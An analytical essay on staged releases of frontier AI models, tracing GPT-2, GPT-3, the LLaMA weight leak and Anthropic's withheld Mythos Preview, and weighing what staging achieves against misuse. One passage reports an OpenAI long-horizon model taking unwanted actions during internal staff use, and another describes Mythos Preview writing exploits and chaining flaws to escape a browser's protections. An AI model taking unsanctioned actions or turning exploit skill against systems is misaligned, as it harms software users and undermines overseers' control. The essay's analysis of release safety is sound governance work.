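# When staged releases of frontier AI models did not go as planned

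## What staged release is and what it assumes

Staged release is the practice of making an AI model available in steps, each with its own users and limits. The developer first gives the model to a few users, or releases a weaker or more restricted version, and looks for problems while they are still small before moving to the next step. OpenAI used the term in 2019 for the release of GPT-2, a model that writes text. By August 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both giving new models to selected partners first, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Some releases in between did not go as the developers had announced, and these are the best test of whether staged release does what its supporters expect.

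### How a model reaches its users

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of them and powerful enough computers can run the model without the developer, train it further and strip out its safety controls. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), a survey of release methods, notes that this helps outside researchers. It also makes misuse hard to track.

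The alternative is hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests over the internet. They do this through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), written by a coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, notes that hosted access does not give users "direct possession of the model". The developer can therefore monitor how people use the model, set limits and cut off a user's access.

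Hosting also lets the developer replace the model behind an app overnight for every user, without anyone installing anything. Such an update is itself a release and can go wrong like any other. Partnership on AI wants developers to repeat their governance checks whenever an update adds significant capabilities.

### Four ways to divide a release

A developer can stage a release by model size, putting out a small, weaker version before the full one. It can also stage by group of users. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) lists company staff, regulators, safety organisations, outside researchers and the public as groups that may each get a different kind of access. The developer can stage by permitted uses, giving everyone the model but keeping some functions off, such as fine-tuning (training the model further on one's own data). Or it can stage by share of traffic,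 giving the new version to a small random share of users, comparing their reactions with everyone else's (an A/B test), and then either raising the share or going back to the old version (a rollback).

These methods catch different problems. A random one per cent of users resembles the rest, so a traffic trial is well suited to finding everyday faults, but it also lets in about one per cent of the people with bad intentions. Limiting access to trusted partners keeps most of those people out. However, partners are unusual users, so a month without problems among them is weak evidence about what teenagers or fraudsters will do. Releasing a small model first gives some idea of how risks grow with size, but may reveal nothing about an ability that only the large model has. Switching functions off leaves them untested. In practice, developers mix the methods.

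### From growing sizes to vetted users

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, starting in February with a model of 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). In November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for anyone to download. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's reasons for releasing the model in stages. The company wanted time to analyse risks between releases and to use what it learned from the smaller models when deciding about the larger ones. It also hoped that, in the meantime, researchers would build defences and the public would get used to mistrusting what it read.

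OpenAI had given four research institutions early access under individually negotiated contracts, and the negotiations were slow. In the same report, Solaiman and colleagues suggested instead vetting each institution once and then letting it use several models on the same terms. They also warned that every added partner makes a leak or hack more likely.

By 2023 Solaiman had moved to the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and was placing release methods on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. Staged release is the second level, defined as a release in steps over a predetermined period, with the intervals meant for monitoring and research. It fits the scale awkwardly because it describes how access changes over time, while the other levels describe how open a model is at a given point. GPT-2 is still listed as "staged", although anyone could download it by then. The survey also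 helps explain why the meaning of "staged release" drifted. After GPT-2, large companies increasingly kept their language models closed, especially those with more than about six billion parameters. A company that never intends to release weights has less reason to stage a release by model size, and instead has to decide who may log in to use the model.

In his post *Staged release*, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that the term no longer had a precise definition for models available only through an API. It meant giving a few people access first and using that phase to notice and fix problems. He was "kinda skeptical" that this mattered much, because most new models were only slightly better than the ones already out, and a developer with sound pre-release tests, strong safeguards and real monitoring would hardly need stages. But he had the impression that no company did all of that well, and he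 expected staging to matter more once a small advance could make catastrophic misuse possible. A commenter thought an equally important reason for staging was that it rules out publishing a model's weights on the first day.

Official guidance included staged release anyway. Partnership on AI recommended limited releases to study a model's effects before full deployment, but called the method a "less-explored guardrail". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can use to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, gives staged access as one example of a safety measure. It mentions limiting access to vetted users, widening access gradually based on monitoring, and withholding the weights at first.

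OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme that places fewer restrictions on security professionals who prove their identity than on the public. OpenAI later made the checks stricter, requiring applicants to show government identification and, from September, individual members to use a physical security key to keep their access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The programme is now called Daybreak, and OpenAI's help page says approval is not automatic.

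This is close to what the GPT-2 team had imagined, except that trusted access may not end as the stages of 2019 did. When OpenAI listed the programme's partners, it promised to keep widening the programme, which makes it a stage. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) instead argues for a permanent arrangement in which the most capable systems would stay behind identity checks, activity logs and revocable permissions, and the public could never download them.

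### The argument and its eight assumptions

The argument for staged release is that some of a new model's faults will show only in use. If few people use the model at first, those faults do little damage before the developer finds them, and later users get either a repaired model or no model. So a staged release does less harm than releasing the same model to everyone at once.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a fault harms one user in 10,000 each day, the developer notices after 20 cases, and a repair takes a week. With a million users, there are 100 cases a day. The developer notices within five hours, but 700 more people are harmed during the repair, for a total of 720. With 10,000 users, there is one case a day, so the developer takes 20 days to notice and the total is 27. The 20 cases before discovery occur either way, but the small stage prevents nearly all the harm between discovery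 and repair. If the stage lasts only two weeks, the developer sees 14 cases, too few to notice the fault, and opens the model to the million users. The total is then 720 again.

The conclusion rests on eight assumptions.

1. *The developer knows which harms to watch for.* Otherwise the time between stages goes into looking for the wrong thing.
2. *Access stays within the stage.* Once outsiders hold the weights or a working login, the release is larger than the developer planned and part of it is out of sight.
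3. *A small stage shows what a large one will.* Otherwise a quiet trial is no reason to expect a quiet launch.
4. *Warnings change the decision.* A developer that sees trouble and goes ahead has learned something and prevented nothing.
5. *A step can be taken back.* If it cannot, finding a fault does not end the harm to the people who already have the model.
6. *Safeguards separate harmful from harmless requests.* A stage that limits what people may do lowers harm only if the limits stop the dangerous requests and leave enough of the others for the model to be useful.
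7. *The developer controls the timetable.* The pause between stages is worth only as much as the developer's power to decide how long it lasts.
8. *Serious risk begins only at release.* Harm that a model does during training or internal testing comes before the first public stage, so staging the release cannot reduce it.

The first assumption is in tension with the argument's starting point. Developers would not need stages if they could foresee the harms, but it is unclear what they should monitor if they cannot. Both can hold if developers know roughly what kind of harm to expect and learn its form and size from use. That is a strong assumption, given that Solaiman found the risks of powerful systems hard even to list.

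It is much harder to keep a model within its stage, or return it to an earlier one, with weights than with hosted access. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Solaiman still thinks restricting downloads has some value, though it is unreliable, because it creates an obstacle. Likewise, for most of the eight assumptions, a partial failure usually removes only part of staging's benefit.

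Harmful requests are difficult to separate from harmless ones, and better software may not solve this problem. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code. A programmer fixing the code and an attacker planning a break-in would type the same words, so trusted access is based on the user as well as the request.

In June 2026, developers' control of the release timetable came into doubt. OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, at the administration's request (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Earlier that month, the president had signed an executive order on vetting advanced models. The order foresees a voluntary preview for the US government before any other trusted partner sees a model, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary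 from the British security think tank RUSI. A developer that agrees to the preview does not set the terms of the first stage alone.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company had given to some of its own staff. The model failed in ways that the pre-release tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. This could be called staged release at its best, with employees as the first stage, but the model was already taking unwanted actions before the release, as usually defined, had begun.

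### What counts as a divergence

A divergence is a documented difference between what the developer said a release would do and what happened, whether in its effects, safety outcome or timetable. Establishing one requires a statement from before the release and evidence from after it.

An ordinary bug does not count as a departure from the release plan. If an app crashes for an hour and engineers repair it, the developer's claims about the model and its safeguards still hold. A commercial delay, such as one caused by a chip shortage or the wish for a better launch date, does not count either, because no safety claim depended on the date. A delay does count when a safety finding or an outside authority forces the developer to change its plans. One example is OpenAI's slowing of its Astra model in August 2026, after it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks.

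It is harder to tell a surprise from a harm that the developer foresaw and accepted. When OpenAI launched its trusted access programme, it warned that its new monitoring might interfere with legitimate security work while the company adjusted it. If an engineer then ran into a false positive, a harmless request that a safeguard treats as dangerous, that was not a divergence, because OpenAI had warned of it. It would have been a divergence if OpenAI had promised a false positive rate of one in a thousand and the true rate had been one in fifty, because OpenAI would have been right about the kind of harm but badly wrong about the amount.

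### Evidence of intent, and what stays hidden

Three kinds of document show what a developer intended. Announcements give dates, users and reasons, though often vaguely. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI hoped to make GPT-5.6 Sol generally available "in the coming weeks", which sets no clear deadline. System cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, are more specific. Safety frameworks set out general rules for when a company will release or withhold a model.

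A company can have more than one framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities and sets the safeguards that each level requires. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. It deals mainly with models in use outside the company. OpenAI (2026) called the older framework the foundation of its approach, while Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors the company's restructuring, called the newer one "watered-down". Anyone who accuses OpenAI of breaking its own rules therefore needs to say which framework they mean.

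The best evidence of whether a harm surprised a developer would be a written record of the risks it had accepted, which would often settle the question. Such records should exist, because OpenAI commits in its newer framework to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The European Commission's code requires the same of its signatories. But signatories must give the full report to the EU's AI Office, not to the public, and their reports of serious incidents also go to the authorities.

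Outsiders can therefore study only a skewed sample of releases, because a smooth release gives nobody a reason to investigate it and a problem that a company corrects in private may never become public. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board committee that can halt releases, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and that its questions had held up models on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain points out that the dates and reasons are still not public. Some harms also stay hidden. Solaiman and colleagues searched public forums for misuse of GPT-2 and conceded that state actors and sophisticated criminals would be hard to observe that way. Known cases can show that an assumption fails, and often how it fails, but they can't be used to estimate the failure rate because nobody has a count of the releases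 in which the assumption held.

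## Harms expected and harms that came: GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed ways people might abuse the model: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, filling social media with abusive or faked posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). It added that there could be "other applications we can't yet anticipate". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the company's own tests had soon shown how easily the model produced malicious-looking text. Because OpenAI had a written forecast when the release began, GPT-2 is a good first test of whether a developer knows which harms to watch for.

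### From withholding to a staged plan

In February, OpenAI published a small version and wrote of the full model, "we are not releasing the trained model". It promised to discuss this strategy publicly after six months but did not promise any larger versions, so this was not yet a staged release. OpenAI also said it was unsure whether the decision was right.

In May, OpenAI updated the same page to announce a staged plan, with gradual releases and early access for partners. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revised stance. But in November, OpenAI wrote that it had "continued with our original staged release plan". The February release became a first stage only in retrospect, because OpenAI did not commit to any further steps in the February text, though its staff may have had some in mind from the start.

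OpenAI gave a different reason for each step. (It first put the three smaller sizes at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later at 124, 355 and 774 million.)

| 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's stated reason for releasing this version |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | It lets researchers experiment while the full model stays private. |
| May | 355 million | It is riskier than the small version but much less risky than the full one, and many groups could already train something similar. |
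| August | 774 million | Monitoring had found no malicious use so far, and people had built several useful applications. |
| November | 1.5 billion | It helps research on detection, is only slightly more convincing than the August version, and completes a test case of staged release. |

In May OpenAI also listed the factors it had weighed, including how easily each model size produced coherent text, how much human work that took, how soon others might publish a similar model, and any evidence of use "in the wild". In August it added that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan to release the full model within a few months. It never said how much misuse, or how convincing a text, would stop a release, so outsiders could not tell whether the evidence was deciding the next step. One of its reasons for the November release did not depend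 on evidence about harm. Other organisations had released larger models since August, and OpenAI continued its staged release to give the field one complete example to study.

### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Of the four institutions with early access, Cornell studied disinformation, the Middlebury Institute studied extremism, the University of Texas at Austin studied the detection of machine-written text, and the University of Oregon studied bias.

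Sarah Kreps, at Cornell, and Miles McCain first had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article, and a person picked the most readable results. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged the generated articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real ones. Solaiman and colleagues broke the results down by model size, giving about 66 per cent for the 355-million-parameter version and about 75 per cent for the two larger ones. Hand-picking the best results imitates how a propaganda team would work, but it hides how much of the output was poor.

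For their second survey, Kreps and McCain dropped the human selection of stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three sizes of GPT-2, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed advertisements and other stray text. Two hundred people per model, recruited online, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10, which averaged 6.07 for the model with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for 774 million and 6.91 for 1.5 billion.

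The last increase was not statistically significant, and OpenAI said that its small size made the company more inclined to publish the full model. That reasoning relied heavily on a sample of 200 readers per model, and Kreps and McCain presumed that the difference would become significant with more respondents. The full model's best stories also did better, with 19 readers giving them top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774 million version. A developer that compares each model only with the one before it can also approve a large total increase through a series of small ones. The full model scored 0.84 points above the version released in May, but 0.65 points of that increase had already come with the August release.

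Many readers who noticed errors or missing sources still rated a story highly because it sounded plausible, though one complained that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two long nuclear wars.

OpenAI hoped that one defence would be detectors, programs that tell machine-written text from human text. In May it published a simple one based on word frequencies, along with large files of sample text from all four sizes of GPT-2. On a test set of half human and half machine text, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, the detector was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest model and 74 per cent for the largest, according to Solaiman and colleagues. By November OpenAI had built a better detector from RoBERTa, a different kind of language model, which was right about 95 per cent of the time for the largest model.

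This was still well below the 99.9 to 99.99 per cent that OpenAI had said in August a working system would probably need. Suppose a platform has a million posts a day, 10,000 of them written by machines. A detector that classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly would catch 9,500 machine posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of the posts it flagged would be human. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, about one in eleven would be. OpenAI agreed that its detector was not good enough to use alone, but released the full model anyway. It recommended combining detection with human judgement and with data about accounts, such as how many of them share an internet address.

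The detection work also revealed a problem with releasing models in order of size. Solaiman and colleagues found that detectors trained on the output of large models also worked on small ones, while detectors trained on small models did worse on large ones. Defenders who train detectors on a small public model are therefore poorly prepared for the larger one released next. The sample files from the full model, which OpenAI could publish without releasing the weights, probably helped them more.

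Middlebury's researchers tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They fine-tuned four copies, one each on manifestos by white supremacist attackers, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, Marxist-Leninist works and anarchist writings. Each copy completed the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is", and the researchers fed the last sentence of each answer back in three times to get a longer text. They collected about 50 texts per copy. Software that sorted the texts by topic largely separated the four ideologies, and each copy had picked up the vocabulary of its sources. The texts were sometimes inconsistent, such as a white supremacist one that attacked Christianity for several lines before going back to attacking Islam.

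In a small trial, Grover, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that can both write and detect fake news, missed most of the fine-tuned texts. But it almost never mistook human writing for machine writing, so its flagging even a few texts from one network of accounts would be good grounds for suspicion. The Middlebury work showed that this kind of misuse was feasible, but did not test whether any extremist group wanted such a tool or whether the texts would win over any recruits.

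OpenAI had much less evidence about actual misuse, because it relied mostly on searching public forums. By November it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so, and no actual cases.

### The replication of August 2019

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a copy of the full model. Later that month Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published one with colleagues in *OpenGPT-2*. Neither student had any prior experience of language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover and, because OpenAI had kept its training data private, followed its description to collect their own from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They estimated that the work used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. On most of the datasets they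 tried, their copy predicted text about as well as the original.

Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, which it was not. They also argued that withholding large language models did harm because they were the best defence against text from such models. The second argument is doubtful because, in OpenAI's own tests, detectors based on RoBERTa beat detectors of the same size based on GPT-2.

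The first argument is stronger, but OpenAI had already acknowledged in February that some researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped only to limit who would do so first and to give the field time for discussion, and it got six months. After the students' release, the delay protected very little, since anyone who wanted a model of this size could download one. The last stage still provided time for research, and both the Middlebury report and Cornell's second survey date from October. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent.

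### How to read "no strong evidence of misuse"

In November OpenAI reported that its monitoring had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This could mean that the caution had worked. For most of 2019, spammers and small-time propagandists could download only weaker versions of GPT-2, while researchers built detectors and the press warned readers. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate skills, who are also the people most likely to wait for a free download. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a 2019 essay, defended the caution, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media.

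It could also mean that the fear was overstated. GPT-2 needed several attempts to produce a good sample, and a person could write a better one. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), Kreps, McCain and Brundage reported that people were largely unable to tell generated news from real news, but that reading it did little to change their views on policy. But propaganda can do harm without changing anyone's views. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which spread misinformation around the 2016 US election, was trying to entrench people's attitudes rather than change them, according to a Brookings article on the Cornell research.

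The fear may also have focused on the wrong part of running an influence operation, a covert campaign to sway public opinion. Ben Nimmo, who investigates these operations for OpenAI, told NPR in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps them produce more text and better translations but does not solve their main problem, which is getting the text in front of people in a credible way. If that was already true in 2019, a better text generator would have changed little.

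People may also have misused GPT-2 without OpenAI noticing. Finding no misuse is strong evidence only if the search was likely to detect it. Suppose there was a 50 per cent chance that somebody had seriously misused the model. If the search had a 90 per cent chance of detecting that misuse, finding none would lower the probability of misuse to 9 per cent. If the search had only a 20 per cent chance, the probability would fall to 44 per cent. Searching public forums for misuse by spies and professional criminals is surely closer to the second case.

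If caution was holding misuse back, misuse should have risen first after the students released their copy in August and then after OpenAI released its own. OpenAI had noticed no rise by November, which slightly supports the view that the fear was overstated, although ten weeks is a short time and the search was weak. Messages and drafts from inside influence operations would be better evidence, because they could show whether the operators had waited for the full model, tried it and found it useless, or never considered it.

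There is some experimental evidence on whether the months of preparation helped. Researchers cited by Solaiman and colleagues found that GLTR, a tool that highlights improbable words, raised untrained people's success at spotting machine text from 54 to 72 per cent. So preparation can work, but it protected the public in 2019 only if people were using such tools.

It seems more likely that the fears about GPT-2 were overstated than that caution prevented harm. The full model was barely more convincing than a version already in circulation, and the free copy had no visible effect. But this evidence is weak and covers only one early model, and OpenAI had also worried about what later, better models would do.

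### GPT-3: better monitoring and different misuse

OpenAI released GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an API in June 2020. Access began with a private beta for invited users, which The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described as free and two months long. OpenAI (2020) said it did not publish the weights because it needed the income, most organisations could not afford to run such large models, and an API made it easier to respond to harmful uses it had not predicted. Customers had to pass a review before their product went live. Reviewers asked who would use the product, how freely those users could generate text, and how the customer would deal with misuse.

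OpenAI still feared disinformation most and had prepared above all for influence operations. It had built its first rules and detection systems around risks such as misleading political text and, for its code-writing model Codex, malicious software. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

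OpenAI had foreseen some of this misuse. Spam was on its February 2019 list, and in 2020 OpenAI named it again as grounds for cutting off a customer. OpenAI later wrote that it had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse, and had anticipated others without expecting them to be so common. Medical spam presumably belongs to the second group. Racist role-play is harder to find in the earlier lists, which were mostly about deceiving or harassing other people. OpenAI thus predicted the kinds of harm fairly well but misjudged how common each would be, which was enough to misdirect its effort. It also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

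OpenAI capped how much text GPT-3 could produce at once because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It later ran a pilot study of long texts and found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke its rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts which spread or boost misleading content might be the greater risk. Staging the release worked in this case because OpenAI learned on a small scale that the safeguard addressed the wrong risk, though it had to relax the safeguard deliberately to find out.

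As real cases came in, OpenAI also revised its rules and the way it detected and responded to violations. It built separate AI systems, called safety classifiers, to check text for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It designed new tests of toxic output because the academic ones often did not reflect the misuse it was seeing. It then used the classifiers and tests to filter the training data of later models. It had filtered GPT-3's data less strictly because it at first thought of the model as an internal research project. Once it was more confident that it could catch misuse, it ended the waiting list for the API.

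OpenAI published no figures for the different kinds of misuse, saying only that it was looking for ways to share them that year. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can check how rare disinformation was, or whether the new rules reduced other kinds of misuse.

The comparison may also be skewed, because a seller of quack remedies produces thousands of similar texts, while a careful propagandist may ask for a few ordinary-looking paragraphs. OpenAI also reviewed each product before launch, which may have deterred or excluded some propagandists. As with GPT-2, then, disinformation could have been rare among GPT-3's users because OpenAI had prepared for it. But OpenAI could now search its customers' requests, so its failure to find much disinformation is more informative than its silence about GPT-2.

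What a developer learns from a staged release also depends on who gets access first. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, warned that a staged release may not reveal every use and recommended that a neutral third party choose who gets early access. With GPT-2, for example, OpenAI picked partners who studied the risks it already worried about, and none of their four projects was about medical spam.

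### What developers report now

Political influence operations did eventually appear. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, has four case studies of covert influence operations, alongside others on romance scams and fraud. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably run from China. One group had generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. These closely resemble the automated social media posts that OpenAI had feared in 2019 and the short content it began to worry about in 2022.

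Many of these campaigns reach few people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate fake think tank with copied academic work and its own index of national sovereignty. Its audience was apparently small.

A Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI exposed in October was more serious. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Category 5, the first operation it had disrupted to reach that level. Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior. They also made fake leaked documents with it, but in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what they published was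 original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. This fits Nimmo's view that credible distribution is harder to get than text. However, some of the evidence for the operation's success comes from the reports of the operators, who had every reason to impress their superior.

Fraud is as prominent in the reports as politics. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Cambodia that ran romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that such groups mostly add AI to what they were already doing. Some also use different companies' models for different parts of the work, so each company sees only part of it.

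Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). In one case, according to Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026), an Iran-linked operation used Anthropic's model Claude to help target US naval forces. OpenAI's February 2019 list of harms covered influence operations and scams, at least in outline. Most of the other areas depend on abilities that GPT-2 did not have, so a reasonable list of harms for one model can go out of date within a few generations. The seven areas do not show which kinds of misuse are common today, because Anthropic chose cases that were notable and new and says that they are not typical.

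## Limited access that did not stay limited: LLaMA and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI could find spammers among GPT-3's users because every request passed through its servers. A developer that gives out a model's weights can't monitor use this way, and one that keeps them can still end up with unauthorised users. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and a week later anyone could download them. In 2026 Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Mythos Preview on its own and its cloud partners' servers and let selected organisations use the model to find security flaws. A few outsiders reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement.

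### Escaped weights and unauthorised use

A developer cannot control a leaked copy of a model's weights, but it can cut off an outsider who gains unauthorized access to a hosted model. If it logged the outsider's requests, it can also review what they did. It cannot take back what the outsider has already obtained, such as a working attack on a piece of software.

A single lapse also spreads much further when recipients have the model's weights. The files are easy to copy, so one careless or dishonest recipient can make them available to anyone, whereas an unauthorised connection to a hosted model serves a few people and becomes easier to notice as they share it.

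Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation in a programme has a one per cent chance of giving outsiders access to the model. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. With 200, it is about 87 per cent. If the organisations hold the weights, a single lapse ends the limited stage. If they use a hosted model, the developer should expect about two lapses among 200 organisations and needs to find them.

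### LLaMA's week of limited access

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, dated 24 February 2023, announced four versions of the model, with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. Meta wanted to help researchers who lacked the computers for larger models, and argued that their lack of access was holding back work on bias, toxic output and misinformation. It chose a noncommercial licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", and would decide case by case which academics, industrial laboratories, and people in government and civil society got access. Like GPT-2 in February 2019, LLaMA had a first release stage but no scheduled second one.

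Approved applicants downloaded the weights. On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Copies spread through BitTorrent, which has no central server to shut down because people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. Somebody also proposed adding the link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. CyberScoop called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public.

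Meta may have vetted applicants lightly. The Decoder cited numerous Reddit comments saying that the company had granted access without much questioning, though anonymous comments are poor evidence. Stricter vetting would have had only a limited effect, because a colleague or an intruder could still have copied an honest recipient's file.

When anyone could already download LLaMA, a Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. Universities that respected the licence still had to apply and wait.

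### Whether the leak changed Meta's policy

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a Senate subcommittee for privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak (U.S. Senate, 2023). They said it had been predictable and that Meta "should have known" the model would spread widely. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what it had done since the leak to track misuse, and whether it had considered offering an API or a sandbox (a closed environment on Meta's own machines) instead of the files.

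Their first and most useful question was how Meta had assessed, before the release, the risk that LLaMA would reach people it had not approved. Meta may have expected a leak and accepted the risk because it thought the consequences tolerable, or it may have trusted the application form to work, in which case its plan failed within a week. The second explanation fits the public announcement better, because Meta presented case-by-case access as a way to prevent misuse.

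About a week after the letter, VentureBeat cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Meta was preparing a next version for commercial use. Zuckerberg had just told staff that the company remained committed to an "open science-based approach". In July Meta released Llama 2 and let people download the weights for research and most commercial uses. This release went further than the leak, because people who downloaded the leaked files had no permission to use them commercially.

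The leak probably did not cause this change alone. Meta was already sharing weights while OpenAI and Google kept their best models on their own servers, and in February it had described LLaMA as a step towards "democratizing access". It also had a commercial motive. Jack Clark, who had run policy at OpenAI during the GPT-2 release and had since co-founded Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter the Monday after the leak that Facebook was using open access to stand out from its rivals. The senators also noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

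The leak may still have made the decision easier. VentureBeat noted that it gave developers worldwide full access to a model of this standard for the first time. Meta could watch them build on LLaMA and see that the damage was slight, and it had less left to protect. Internal plans for Llama 2 from before 3 March would show how much the leak mattered. Meta's public actions suggest that it was already moving towards openness and that the leak may have sped this up, not that the leak taught it to guard its weights.

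### The harm from the leaked files

Three months after the leak, the senators had every reason to list the harm it had done, but they found little. People had used LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. When asked to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son to get money, LLaMA complied and ChatGPT refused. Stanford University had built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA and soon took it offline after it gave false and troubling answers. But VentureBeat reported that Meta had given Stanford permission to use the weights, so the university could have built Alpaca without the leak. The U.S. Senate letter relied on what was "easy to imagine" for spam and cybercrime.

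Three months was a short time for evidence of misuse to emerge, criminals seldom name their software, and no server recorded what people did with the leaked copies. After July, the leak's effect became almost impossible to measure because anyone who wanted a model from Meta could take Llama 2. If a fraudster used the original LLaMA in 2024, the leak had saved them very little trouble, since Llama 2 was already available.

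The lack of known harm probably reflects the limited abilities of language models in 2023 more than any safety in losing control of one. Losing control of an image generator had worse results. The senators cited Stable Diffusion, whose developer published its weights after a leak, as a tool that people had used to make pornographic fakes of real people. By 2026, Anthropic had a model that could find and exploit flaws in most of the world's software, and losing control of it would be more serious still.

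### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In tests, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote working exploits, programs that use such flaws to break in. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that it once combined four flaws to escape a browser's protective layers. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked for exploits in the evening and had them by morning. An attacker with no more training could presumably have done the same with access to the model.

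Anthropic therefore kept the model from the public and started Project Glasswing, which gave it to defenders first. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security firm CrowdStrike and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. The partners were to use the model for defensive work, and Anthropic would share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

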